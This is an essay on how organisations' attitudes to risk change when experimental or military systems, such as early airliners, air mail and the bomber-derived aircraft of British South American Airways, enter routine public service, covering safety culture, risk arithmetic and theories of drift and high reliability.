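# How organisations' risk cultures change when experimental or military systems enter routine public service

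## What changes when an experimental or military system begins public service

Many machines that carry the public began as experiments or military equipment. Airliners and driverless taxis both passed from testing into regular use by people who had no part in building them, and companies that release AI models to the public go through something similar. The people who run such a system must revise what they count as an acceptable risk. A test pilot who takes a prototype up for the first time knows that it may fail and accepts the danger as part of the job. The pilot has gone through the likely failures with the engineers, wears a parachute and may refuse the flight. A passenger who boards an airliner of the same type some years later has no parachute, has probably not considered how the aircraft might fail, and assumes that somebody has already removed the danger.

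A system is experimental, legally or in practice, while its makers are still testing it and expect its users to know that it may fail. It is in routine service, or operational, once it runs regularly for the public, on a schedule or on demand.

### Safety culture and risk culture

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, brought the term "safety culture" into use in 1986, when its advisers reviewed the accident at the Chernobyl reactor. They did not define it precisely until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991): an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention that their significance warrants. It has two parts, the framework of policies and duties that managers provide and the way staff respond to it. The advisers expected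 everyone in the industry to say they already did all this, so they added a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry on radiation protection, records that by 2016 the agency had widened its wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general.

*What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several definitions of the term, including "the way we do things around here", and says that none is universally accepted. They overlap enough to support a working definition of safety culture as the shared values, habits and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in its daily work.

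The psychologist Edgar Schein described three levels of organisational culture to explain why outsiders find it hard to see and managers find it hard to change. *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter in a National Academies report on American aviation, sets them out. Artefacts are the visible part, such as dress, office layout and how an organisation rewards and punishes people. Espoused beliefs and values are what it professes in mission statements and written policies. Beneath both lie shared assumptions, which members have drawn from how earlier decisions turned out and now take so much for granted that they can hardly put them into words. Schein (2014) used hospital hand-washing as an example of doctors working on assumptions that differed from what their hospitals professed. Rules and persuasion had failed to make doctors wash their hands often enough, until somebody called groups of them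 together and sincerely asked why. The doctors spoke of inconvenience and lost time, and hospitals responded by installing dispensers that were quick to use.

An organisation that moves from testing to public service can rewrite its manuals in a few months, but its assumptions will still come from the years of testing. Questionnaires are a weak way to find out what those assumptions are. The National Academies warn that a survey captures only the surface of a culture at one moment. Many staff also do not respond. When the safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) surveyed its own staff in 2023, 37 per cent replied.

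Risk culture is a broader term than safety culture. It means an organisation's shared sense of which risks are acceptable, who may accept them and on what evidence. A flight-test team may have an excellent safety culture, briefing every sortie, reporting every fault and stopping at any doubt, and still accept a one-in-a-few-hundred chance of losing a prototype on each flight. An equally diligent airline that accepted the same risk would lose aircraft every day. A careful test team can therefore have a risk culture that is unsuitable for public service.

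Five things change when a system enters public service: who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, how many trips the system makes, what standard the regulator applies, how much pressure there is to earn revenue and keep to the timetable, and who is in charge from day to day.

### Who bears the risk

Informed consent means accepting a risk after learning what it is, as test pilots do. Soldiers in a military transport know that their work is dangerous, but they go where their officers send them. Airline passengers know that aircraft sometimes crash, but nobody tells them the odds for their aircraft and route, and nobody asks the people who live under the flight path whether they accept the risk. Paying passengers can still give informed consent. In the United States, companies may sell seats on spacecraft that the government has not certified as safe if they tell passengers so in writing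 and the passengers sign. Most public transport requires no such form, on the assumption that the risk is too small to need one.

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it. He assumed that society had found roughly the best balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error, so accident records would show what risks people accept. He plotted the risk of death in each activity against an estimate of its benefit and found two bands, one for voluntary activities such as skiing and a much lower one for involuntary activities. From the gap, he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary risks with the same benefit.

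The figure became famous, but it rests on very little data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked the same data and found that the involuntary curve had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen fitted lines to the remaining points, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities and with the 1.8 power for voluntary ones. Because the slopes differ, the lines cross, and at that point the ratio is one to one. They wrote that any numerical ratio drawn from these data "would seem speculative". They also objected more generally that accident records show how large a risk was, not how large people thought it was when they took it.

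In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that survey respondents think the current risks of most activities are too high, which casts doubt on the assumption that society has already found the right balance. They also report that voluntariness is one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

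The thousandfold ratio is best left aside, but the direction of the effect looks sound, and Otway and Cohen themselves thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk play an important part. Starr put commercial aviation among the involuntary risks, although nobody has to fly. Passengers choose the trip but not the maintenance schedule or the weather in which the captain will land, and if something goes wrong, many of them may die together. Public reaction also does not track the number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but damaged the prospects of the whole nuclear power industry. A developer used to judging a failure by the harm it did may badly misjudge the consequences of the same failure in public service.

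### How often the risk comes round

Exposure is the number of trips, hours, miles or uses over which an organisation runs a risk. The expected number of losses is the exposure multiplied by the chance of a loss on each trip. The table compares a test programme of a hundred flights with the world's airlines, which make about 40 million flights a year.

| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 100 test flights | Expected losses in 40 million airline flights |
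|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 4,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 40 |

Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). If one flight in 100 ended in the loss of the aircraft, a rate a test programme might survive, airlines would lose more than a thousand aircraft a day. Even at one in a million, they would lose one about every nine days. Airlines now do better than that. Eight flights in 2025 had fatal accidents, about one in 4.8 million. IATA counted 51 accidents in all, or 1.32 per million flights, but that total includes accidents that caused costly damage and hurt nobody, such as a tail scraping the runway on take-off.

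As traffic grows, a constant accident rate produces more accidents each year. Amalberti (2023), in *Safety tested by humans and organisations*, reports that airline safety improved more than tenfold between 1962 and 2022, while the number of passengers grew sevenfold. Flights grew less than passenger numbers because aircraft became larger, but a good part of the safety improvement must have gone into keeping the yearly number of accidents from rising.

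The same arithmetic limits what testing can prove. If a craft has the same chance *p* of being lost on every flight, the probability that it completes *n* flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a craft with a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight and a programme of a hundred flights, this probability is 0.37, so a machine far too dangerous for the public would survive its tests more than a third of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so *n* flights without a loss rule out, with the customary 95 per cent confidence, only loss rates worse than about 3 in *n*. For a hundred flights, that is about 3 in 100. Ruling out rates worse than 1 in a million would take about three million flights without a loss, or four weeks of the world's airline traffic.

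### Permission to experiment and certification

No test programme flies three million times, so a regulator deciding whether the public may board needs grounds beyond test flights. Certification is the regulator's finding that a design or an operator meets the standard for carrying the public, and it covers much more than how the prototype flies. According to the National Academies, the FAA's safety office certifies aircraft, approves their production and oversees their airworthiness for as long as they fly. It also certifies pilots, mechanics and airlines.

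When a regulator permits an experiment, it limits who can be harmed while the makers find out whether the machine is safe. It does not judge the machine safe enough for the public. In the United States, an aircraft under test flies under an experimental certificate. It usually may not carry people or goods for hire, and its operator must tell anyone on board that it is experimental. Armed forces generally approve their own aircraft for their own purposes, so a military transport can have years of hard service and still lack the civil approval an airline would need.

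An organisation may call a system operational while it is still discovering how the system fails, as NASA did when it declared the Space Shuttle operational after four flights. Accident investigators later disputed that label. A certificate establishes who may legally board, but not whether the system can still fail in ways its operators do not expect. In a risk culture where people treat the certificate as settling both questions, they will stop looking for new problems too soon.

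### Revenue, the timetable and new staff

A test programme exists to produce knowledge, so a flight that engineers call off because of a doubtful reading is still partly useful. When an airline cancels a flight, it fails to provide the journey it sold, has to rebook a cabin full of people, and has an aircraft in the wrong city the next morning. The National Academies point out that companies need profits to survive and that an airline could be perfectly safe only by not operating. Margins can be thin. In 2026 IATA cut its forecast of that year's combined airline profit from $41 billion to $23.0 billion. The lower figure is about $600 a flight, based on the number of flights made in 2025. Safety and production can also conflict at nuclear plants, and the IAEA advisers wanted operators to declare in writing that safety overrides the demands of production and project schedules where necessary.

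Commercial pressure can also encourage safety, because accidents are expensive. The National Academies cite the aluminium company Alcoa, which combined a remarkable safety record with high profits under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000. Amalberti observes that low-cost airlines are in many cases safer than their older competitors, though he leaves open whether this is because of how they work or simply because they are new. But revenue reliably makes it harder to stop, because someone with a doubt must ask colleagues to disappoint paying customers, whereas in a test programme everyone half expected delays.

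The people who run a system in public service are very often new to it. The engineers who developed it move on to the next one, and pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and managers take over. The IAEA holds the operating organisation responsible for the safety of the plant, and designers and builders responsible for the quality of what they deliver, even though safety continues to depend on their work. Its advisers ask for clear reporting lines and few, simple interfaces. These matter because developers know which margins are thin and which test results they never fully explained, while operators know only as much of this as reaches them in manuals and training. Operators in turn learn things about daily use that designers never hear unless someone tells them.

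The new staff may also take a long time to acquire a culture that suits routine service. Amalberti dates the end of aviation's pioneering phase to 1970, half a century after airlines began selling tickets. He credits the following decade with ending the dominance of overbearing captains, the "cowboys", and bringing regulated cooperation into the cockpit.

Evidence on how organisations handle the change comes from accident investigations, histories, accident statistics, laboratory experiments, company documents and insiders' accounts. None of it follows many organisations through the change under controlled conditions, and it is hard to see how any study could. Few technologies make this change, researchers cannot randomly assign companies to carry passengers or continue testing, and the machine, staff, rules and traffic tend to change together. The way accidents are counted also changes.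 IATA excludes test flights and flights for military purposes from its accident figures, so an aircraft type has no record there until it enters airline service.

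## Theories of how routine service changes attitudes to risk

Researchers disagree about how routine service changes an organisation's risk culture. Some hold that organisations become safe by giving up things they value, such as record performances and personal discretion (here, the "constraint" view). Others hold that each uneventful trip makes people slightly less careful, so a long run of success is itself a danger (the "erosion" view). Sociologists have also argued since the 1980s over whether any organisation can keep a sufficiently complicated technology safe, and their evidence is relevant to both views.

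### Becoming safer by giving things up

The constraint view comes largely from medicine. In *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005) asked why industries that borrowed safety tools from aviation and nuclear power became safer, but stopped improving well before they matched those two industries. They attributed this mostly to trade-offs between safety and both performance and the way professionals preferred to work. They did not blame the tools or the competence of the staff.

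They compared aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, food, road transport and health care by catastrophes per exposure. They call a system ultrasafe if it has fewer than about one catastrophe per million exposures. The table gives some of their figures.

| Activity | Approximate chance of a catastrophe per exposure |
|---|---|
| Climbers who reach more than three 8,000-metre Himalayan peaks | more than 1 in 30 |
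| Surgery, overall | almost 1 in 10,000 |
| Larger French chemical companies | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Anaesthesia, healthy patients | about 1 in a million |
| Civil aviation, nuclear power, European railways | less than 1 in a million |

Industries count exposure differently (civil aviation by departures, military aviation by flying hours), and Amalberti and colleagues trusted the ranking more than the numbers. They derived five barriers from the ranking. A feature of the work is a barrier at a given level of safety if every activity at that level or below has the feature and every safer activity lacks it. An industry meets the barriers roughly in order as it becomes safer.

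The lowest barrier is the absence of any limit on performance. Where people try to achieve as much as they can, the risk of death approaches 1 in 100 per exposure. Amalberti and colleagues put pioneering systems in this category, along with amateur ones and the most daring heart operations on children. The people involved are often highly skilled, and the danger comes from testing the limits of their ability. To cross the barrier, an industry must forbid some things that its best people could probably do. Airlines restrict which aircraft a pilot may fly, in what weather and with what equipment out of order, even if the pilot is competent to exceed those limits. These restrictions keep passengers safe, but they also mean that flights are often late, rerouted or cancelled.

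Systems also become safer as professionals give up some of their autonomy. Drivers each have their own destination and regard one another as obstacles, and road traffic becomes safer only as they put the shared use of the road ahead of their own goals. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies feared that one more catastrophe anywhere would ruin them all, so they accepted common norms, reported near misses (events that could have ended in an accident but did not) and gave plant operators less discretion. These changes also made them money, because their plants shut down less often. In aviation, crew resource management reduced pilots' authority by training crews to share information and challenge the captain.

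An industry that has accepted limits and teamwork may still depend on craftsmen, whose customers choose them by name. Amalberti and colleagues contrast the craftsman with the equivalent actor, a professional trained to be interchangeable with colleagues. Airline passengers neither know who is flying nor mind a last-minute change of captain. Patients feel much the same about anaesthetists, but most ask for a particular surgeon and remember the name. Small French firms that make cheese or fireworks to order are like surgeons in this respect, and their risk of catastrophe is higher than 1 in 10,000.

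The two remaining barriers result from success. As a system becomes safer, the public tolerates each remaining accident less, and managers and professionals make rules that protect themselves from blame and leave colleagues to cope with the effects. Amalberti and colleagues want somebody senior enough to weigh all the risks together, an approach they call system-level arbitration. Their example is French blood transfusion after the scandal of the 1980s, when many patients caught HIV from untested blood. Dozens of new controls greatly reduced the risk of infection, but donors stayed away, doctors transfused less blood, and severe anaemia returned after almost disappearing.

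Simplification is the last step. European aviation regulators were issuing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year, although the accident rate had been flat for years. Nobody removed old ones because nobody knew which worked. Pilots responded by breaking more rules. Accidents had become so rare that people forgot to report them. Software meant to protect aircraft from pilots' errors had become an important cause of near misses and accidents because crews misunderstood its logic.

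Because organisations overcome the barriers in order, copying another industry's tools can be a mistake. Airlines worked on limits, autonomy and equivalence in the 1980s and 1990s, then turned to arbitration and simplification. Hospitals in 2005 had not yet mastered limits on performance, so copying what airlines were doing that year would have addressed the wrong problem. The same should hold for any organisation fresh from a test programme, which probably needs more rules even though a mature airline may be right to cut some.

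Crossing the barriers has another drawback besides cancelled flights. Amalberti (2016), in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, divides an organisation's safety into imposed safety, which comes from rules, and managed safety, which comes from people's skill in handling surprises. Craftsmen rely mostly on skill and ultrasafe systems mostly on rules, and Amalberti thinks any large gain in imposed safety reduces managed safety. Crews that seldom meet abnormal situations get little practice at handling them.

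The five barriers are weak evidence about what happens when a system enters service, because Amalberti and colleagues compared different industries at one time and did not follow any organisation across a barrier. Their definition also guarantees part of the result, since a feature qualifies as a barrier only if it already separates the safer activities from the more dangerous ones. The direction of causation is unclear too. They say that interchangeable professionals need stable working conditions, which emergency surgery does not offer, but stable conditions would make the work safer whoever did it. The contrast between surgeons and anaesthetists is also weaker than it looks, because the anaesthesia figure covers healthy patients and the surgery figure does not. The scheme still implies that an organisation entering public service should become safer as it restricts its experts, and should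 stop improving if it keeps relying on exceptional individuals.

### How success erodes caution

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who began by designing control systems for hazardous plants, came to distrust explanations of accidents that stopped at human error. Workers never follow instructions to the letter, because whoever wrote them could not foresee every circumstance. Following them exactly would disrupt the work, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. Investigators will therefore find a broken rule after any accident. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) instead proposes modelling the pressures under which people choose among the many ways of doing a job.

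Rasmussen's model is a space bounded by bankruptcy, a workload staff cannot bear, and the limit of safe operation. Inside the space, people vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But managers push activity away from bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Together these pressures slowly move everyday practice towards the safety boundary, a process called drift.

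People do not notice the drift because hazardous systems have several defences, so that no single failure causes an accident. Someone who neglects one defence sees no ill effect and concludes that the shortcut was harmless, but that is true only if others have maintained the remaining defences. Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment and excess loads had impaired the ship's stability, and too many passengers were aboard. Managers had also transferred it to a port where the berth required a different docking procedure, and were pressing the crew for time. Each decision made sense in the department that made it, but none of the people making the decisions could see their combined effect. Rasmussen argues that if the crew had avoided the final error, some other everyday variation would have triggered the accident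 later.

Rasmussen doubted the usual remedies because people adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and safety campaigns counter the pressure for efficiency only while they last. He thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. Test programmes already do something like this. If the model is right, entry into service makes things worse because the pressure for efficiency grows and nobody any longer has the job of finding the boundary.

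Starbuck and Milliken's *Challenger* (1988), a study of the Space Shuttle's loss in 1986, puts more weight on what people come to believe. Repeated success and gradual acclimatisation change how likely decision-makers think the next success is. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system in the light of experience. This fine-tuning, as Starbuck and Milliken call it, lowers the probability of success and continues until something serious goes wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a related process, the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a warning sign as normal because earlier cases did no harm. *System Effects* applies her ideas to the Shuttle.

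A simple calculation shows why fine-tuning is so hard to detect from inside an organisation. Suppose an operator begins with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the vehicle on each trip, and after every hundred successful trips managers trim the safety margins enough to double that chance. The operator has a 53 per cent chance of completing 600 trips without a loss. If the risk had been constant, 600 clean trips would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, anything worse than about 1 in 200. But after the sixth cut in margins, the next trip carries a risk of 1 in 156. The managers' growing confidence would be reasonable if the margins had stayed the same, but all 600 trips were made with wider margins than the next one will have.

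Some evidence from business suggests that success makes people cling to what worked. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied airlines and trucking companies over ten years that included a radical change in their business environment. Companies that had been more successful before the change persisted more with their old strategies afterwards, and this persistence hurt their performance. In a companion laboratory study, successful participants were more satisfied and more confident, and they sought less information from critics. The companies' losses were commercial, however, and persistence is not quite the same as fine-tuning, in which a company changes what it does by trimming its safety margins.

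Rasmussen's main evidence comes from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, which he attributes to "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under pressure to cut costs. Investigators of a disaster nearly always find neglected defences. They do not examine companies that neglected similar defences and had no accident, or companies that came under the same pressure and did not drift, so nobody can tell from these cases how often drift ends in disaster. The model also doesn't specify how fast practice moves or where the boundary is, so it would be difficult to refute before an accident, even though it explains a good deal afterwards.

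### Whether organisation can master dangerous technology

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Borrie (2014) sets out the reasoning in *A Limit to Safety*. Parts fail in every system. In a complex system, these failures can combine in ways that operators did not expect and cannot at first understand. If the system is also tightly coupled, with no slack between its parts, failures spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident because the system's design makes it possible.

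Adding defences may not help, because a spare component makes the system more complicated and harder to understand, and can encourage people to take more risks. Perrow also saw a contradiction in how such a system should be managed. People on the spot need freedom to use their judgement because the system is complex, but its tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, and an organisation can hardly have both.

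Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity company. Drawing on this fieldwork in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) concluded that all three ran hazardous, tightly coupled systems far more reliably than organisation theory predicted. Such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations.

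The carrier study is the most relevant here because it describes a military system in which danger had become routine. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, observed flight operations at sea on ships whose crews turned over almost completely about every forty months. The formal hierarchy was steep, but during flying people worked almost as equals. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt operations on seeing something wrong. Superiors did not punish mistaken halts and often publicly praised correct ones. As an aircraft came in to land, up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening to the settings for the gear that would stop it. During the researchers' 1987 visit, USS *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings had required about a million individual settings, and the ship had no record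 of losing an aircraft to a wrong one.

Rochlin and colleagues credited much of this to the turnover. Newcomers arrived constantly, so everyone was always teaching or learning, and people kept re-examining the procedures. They named the usual civilian combination of "stability, routinization, and lack of challenge and variety" as a major threat to reliability, because it leads to complacency. This is hard to reconcile with the constraint view, in which stable conditions make equivalent actors possible. Amalberti and colleagues deal with the problem by separating two kinds of organisation. In their scheme, organisations that cannot refuse work, such as military units and intensive care wards, put production first, rely on expertise and adaptation, and can do better than 1 catastrophe in 10,000 exposures. Airlines can refuse work, so they can put safety first and reach perhaps 1 in a million.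 If this is right, a military system that begins carrying the public should give up some of the flexibility that served it well at sea or in combat. Air traffic control fits the pattern. Rochlin and colleagues remark that controllers, whose turnover is low, deliberately keep wide safety margins, with fixed rules such as keeping aircraft five miles apart.

Pressure also affected the carrier crews. The Navy shortened one ship's training before deployment by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise. They described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it was not ready until the situation was already clearly dangerous. It was therefore much harder for a ship to decline a deployment than for a sailor on deck to stop a landing.

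The Berkeley studies offer only limited evidence that organisation can control danger, because the researchers chose organisations with excellent records, just as Rasmussen chose disasters. They also studied parts of larger bodies, and *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that flight operations may not represent the whole carrier, let alone the Navy. Longer records exist, but they are crude. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Navy figures reported in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Changes in the amount of flying probably cannot completely explain a fall of more than a hundredfold. But these figures are totals, not rates, and they do not separate the effects of better organisation from those of better aircraft.

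The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons. He found near-accidents unknown to outsiders and concluded that Perrow's theory described the nuclear forces better, although their discipline, layers of safeguards and lack of accidental detonations had seemed to favour the reliability theorists. *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of the research, gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often introduced hidden faults that could disable several defences at once. Tight coupling meant that when one system failed, others soon followed. People's loyalty to their own units' interests limited what the organisation learned from accidents and near-accidents.

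Borrie collects cases that show the danger. In 1961 a B-52 bomber jettisoned two nuclear bombs over North Carolina, and on one of them a single low-voltage switch prevented detonation after every other safeguard had failed. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American warning computers to give a false warning of a massive Soviet missile attack. During the 1970s the Air Force resisted weapons scientists' proposals to add safety devices to warheads because it preferred to spend its budget on new weapons.

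A reliability theorist can answer that the switch held, staff identified the false alarm, and no accidental war occurred. Sagan's archival evidence is not enough to establish how likely a war was, because nobody knows how many similar faults the safeguards stopped early or how close the worst ones came to causing a war. It does undermine the claim that the organisation learned well from its mistakes. Borrie reports that Sagan wanted to shift the burden of proof onto those who expect nuclear weapons to remain safe indefinitely, rather than let them appeal to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

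If Perrow is right, attitudes matter less than either the constraint or the erosion view suggests. Changes in culture could reduce accidents, but every trip in a complex, tightly coupled system would still carry some minimum risk, and routine service would mean many more trips.

### Evidence that would separate the theories

Constraint and erosion can occur in the same organisation at the same time. An airline may leave its pilots very little discretion while its managers lengthen the intervals between inspections. Amalberti's first three barriers mostly concern people who do the work, whereas Rasmussen found drift at every level of the organisation. A study that looked only at pilots could therefore miss erosion among managers.

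The most obvious test of these theories is how accident rates change after entry into service. On the constraint view, the rate per trip should fall as restrictions take hold, perhaps with long plateaus. On the erosion view, it should rise during quiet periods and drop after a serious accident frightens people. Perrow would expect it to level off above zero. A single late accident doesn't show which view is right, because even a constant risk eventually produces an accident. Changes in risk are also hard to detect when accidents are rare. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year, each with a 1 in a million risk of a loss, would average one loss every ten years. If drift quadrupled the risk, the airline would still have a two in three chance of no losses in the next year. A useful comparison needs many operators or very many trips, and some way to allow for improvements in the machine.

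Near misses are more plentiful, but counting them can mislead. The number of reports may change because the work has become more or less dangerous, or because people have become more or less willing to report. Bennett notes that anaesthetists made great progress by studying incidents that were frequent and easy to identify, while those involved in nuclear close calls have strong incentives to hide them. Even the admired carrier crews kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time. An organisation's response to a near miss is better evidence than the count. If it tightens a limit although nobody was hurt, it is behaving as the constraint view predicts. If it cites the event as evidence that the safeguards work and leaves the limit alone or relaxes it, caution is eroding.

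The power of dissenters is harder to measure. If routine service constrains risk-taking, the right to stop an operation should come to depend on a person's role instead of their prestige, so that a junior employee can use it against a famous captain. If routine service erodes caution, that right can remain in the manual but become harder to use, because customers are waiting and past successes are treated as reasons to go ahead. Investigators can look at how often people stopped an operation, what happened to those who turned out to be wrong, and who had the burden of proof. In a cautious organisation, those who want to go ahead must show that it is safe. If doubters must instead show that it is unsafe, the burden has shifted, and minutes and memos written before any accident may record when this happened.

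## Airlines: from air mail and wartime flying to standard procedures

Airlines have the longest record of carrying the public in machines that began as experiments or weapons. That record includes organisations that changed their risk culture, one that refused to, and one whose safety culture apparently got worse after decades of success. In the United States, it begins with air mail.

### The air mail and the first airlines

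Army pilots opened a regular air mail route between New York and Washington in May 1918. The Post Office replaced them with civilians that August and ran the service until 1927. The first mail planes had no instruments, radios or navigational aids, according to *Airmail* (2008), a short official history by the US Postal Service.

Otto Praeger, the official in charge, tried to run the service like a railway. HistoryNet reports that two pilots refused to leave a foggy Long Island field in November 1918, after a crash in the same weather had killed a pilot nearby. The field manager agreed with them. Praeger cabled back "Start the Mail Ship Without a Minute's Delay", and when the two gave up after a short flight, he fired them. In July 1919, after a fortnight with 15 crashes and two deaths, another pilot refused to take off from the same field in fog, and pilots along the whole eastern seaboard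 stopped work. The strike lasted less than a week. Officials in Washington gave up the power to decide whether it was safe to fly. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airmail Pilots* reports that, under the settlement, nobody had to fly in severe weather unless the local manager had first test-flown the route.

HistoryNet credits this concession with saving many lives and puts 20 of the service's 35 pilot deaths before 1920, but other counts contradict that. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008) reports that of the first 40 pilots, three died in crashes in 1919 and nine in 1920. A newspaper report, *Air mail completes year without a single fatality* (1922), gives 17 deaths in the year before July 1921 and none in the next twelve months. If these figures are right, the worst period came after the strike, so moving the decision to the airfield was not enough by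 itself.

The air mail service changed in several ways around 1921. The Post Office had begun installing radio stations that gave pilots the weather, and it withdrew an all-metal German aircraft after several pilots died in fires. Praeger left office when the presidency changed hands. The new Postmaster General, Will Hays, dropped almost every side route to concentrate on the line across the continent. According to *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955), the share of scheduled flying completed rose from 86 to 94 per cent in a year. Safety and punctuality therefore improved together, and neither came at the expense of the other. By 1925 beacons lit the whole route. Mail pilots flew about 2.5 million miles that year, a third of them at night, with one fatal accident.

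Individual pilots' habits changed more slowly. Tex Marshall, a former test pilot, flew the mail for seven years, so low that he barely cleared silos and steeples. Praeger's first rule for pilots, listed before the one requiring a safety check, had forbidden stunts. He had wanted to limit the risks pilots took for fun, but he insisted that they take risks to keep to the timetable.

In 1934 the Army had to take over the mail again after President Roosevelt's administration cancelled the airlines' contracts over alleged collusion. The Army Air Corps had ten days to prepare. Its chief, General Foulois, had said that would be enough, and later admitted he had "answered casually". The airlines had flown mostly at night in modern aircraft, but most Army mail planes had open cockpits, and only 31 of the 250 pilots had more than 50 hours of night flying. Mechanics who had never worked with flight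 instruments sometimes put compasses where the pilot could not see them.

The operation had 66 crashes and 12 deaths in 1.5 million miles, or one death for every 125,000 miles, although the count includes three men who died on practice flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Corps lost 46 people in flying accidents in 1933, 54 in 1934 and 47 in 1935. Its 1934 losses were therefore not far from normal for a military force, but some of them came on a public service, and within three weeks of the operation's start Roosevelt had summoned Foulois to the White House. Foulois suspended flights, removed the least experienced pilots and cut the routes from 17 to eight. Two more fatal accidents followed before deliveries became routine, and the airlines were carrying the mail again by June.

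By then the airlines had worked under federal rules for seven years. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the first federal regulator, companies that wanted to sell air transport had asked for regulation because they feared that unlicensed pilots and uninspected aircraft would lead to disaster. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 told the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Woolard's history thesis, *Divided by Design* (2026), identifies two flaws in this arrangement. The department had to promote the industry it regulated, and it had to judge its own standards when it investigated accidents. It began publishing its findings only after a wooden wing failure killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931.

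Scheduled flying was already safer than other civil flying. TIME's *1.66% Safer* reported official figures for the first half of 1930 as the number of years someone flying 10,000 miles a year could expect to fly before a fatal crash. The figure was 282 years on scheduled aircraft and 36 on sightseeing, instruction and similar flights. Six months earlier, the scheduled figure had been 106 years. A good deal of this gain is probably due to chance, since the Mackinac Center (2003) counts only 24 fatal accidents in all of 1929.

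Improvement after that was uneven. American airlines flew 22 million passenger miles for each passenger death in 1933, 10 million in 1936 and 22 million again in 1938, according to TIME's *Safety Upstairs* (1940). The figure rose to 82 million in 1939. So federal licensing did not bring a steady fall in risk during those years. In British air transport, which operated under different laws, accidents causing death or injury fell from one every 357,000 aircraft miles in 1919–24 to one every 1,279,000 in 1925–29, according to Air Ministry figures in the newspaper report *One Accident*.

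### Wartime habits at British South American Airways

British South American Airways (BSAA) flew its first service on 1 January 1946, in aircraft derived from the Lancaster bomber. Its chief executive, the Australian Don Bennett, had led the Pathfinders, the force that marked targets for Bomber Command. Sixty of the airline's aircrew and staff had also served in the Pathfinders. The table lists BSAA's main passenger losses.

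| Date | Aircraft and place | Deaths | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1946 | York, Bathurst (now Banjul) | 24 | Overweight take-off at night; the pilot had flown the type for five hours |
| April 1947 | York, Dakar | 6 | Third attempt to land in fog; the suggested alternative airport was not on the pilot's chart |
| August 1947 | Lancastrian *Star Dust*, Andes | 11 | Descended into mountains, probably after an unforecast jet stream slowed the aircraft |
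| January 1948 | Tudor *Star Tiger*, near Bermuda | 31 | Disappeared |
| January 1949 | Tudor *Star Ariel*, Bermuda to Jamaica | 20 | Disappeared |

Flight Safety Australia's *No place for a hero* (2022) quotes a calculation in a long-sealed government file that, up to the end of August 1947, BSAA had killed one passenger for every 385 it carried. When Peter Masefield, an Air Ministry official, confronted Bennett with the losses, Bennett replied, "We've had fewer casualties than we did in the Pathfinders." This was no doubt true, but he was judging an airline by the standard of a bomber force, which his passengers had not agreed to.

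The airline's daily practice followed from the same outlook. One crew flew the whole London–Santiago route, 24 flying hours over three days, and the pilots also navigated. The chief pilot, Gordon Store, who came from outside the Pathfinders, wanted simulator and instrument training and checklists. Some pilots resisted, and at least one refused to use a checklist. Bennett relied on mnemonics. He once took off with the elevators locked and landed using the trim tabs, which few other pilots could have done. During the war, when a training base had cancelled flying because of low cloud, he flew a circuit and then ordered the crews into the air. He had about 9,000 hours of experience when 1,000 was exceptional. He was the opposite of the "equivalent actor", the interchangeable professional on whom safe airlines depend. Bennett prided himself on never asking anyone to do what he would not do himself,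 but that sets a safe limit only if everyone flies equally well.

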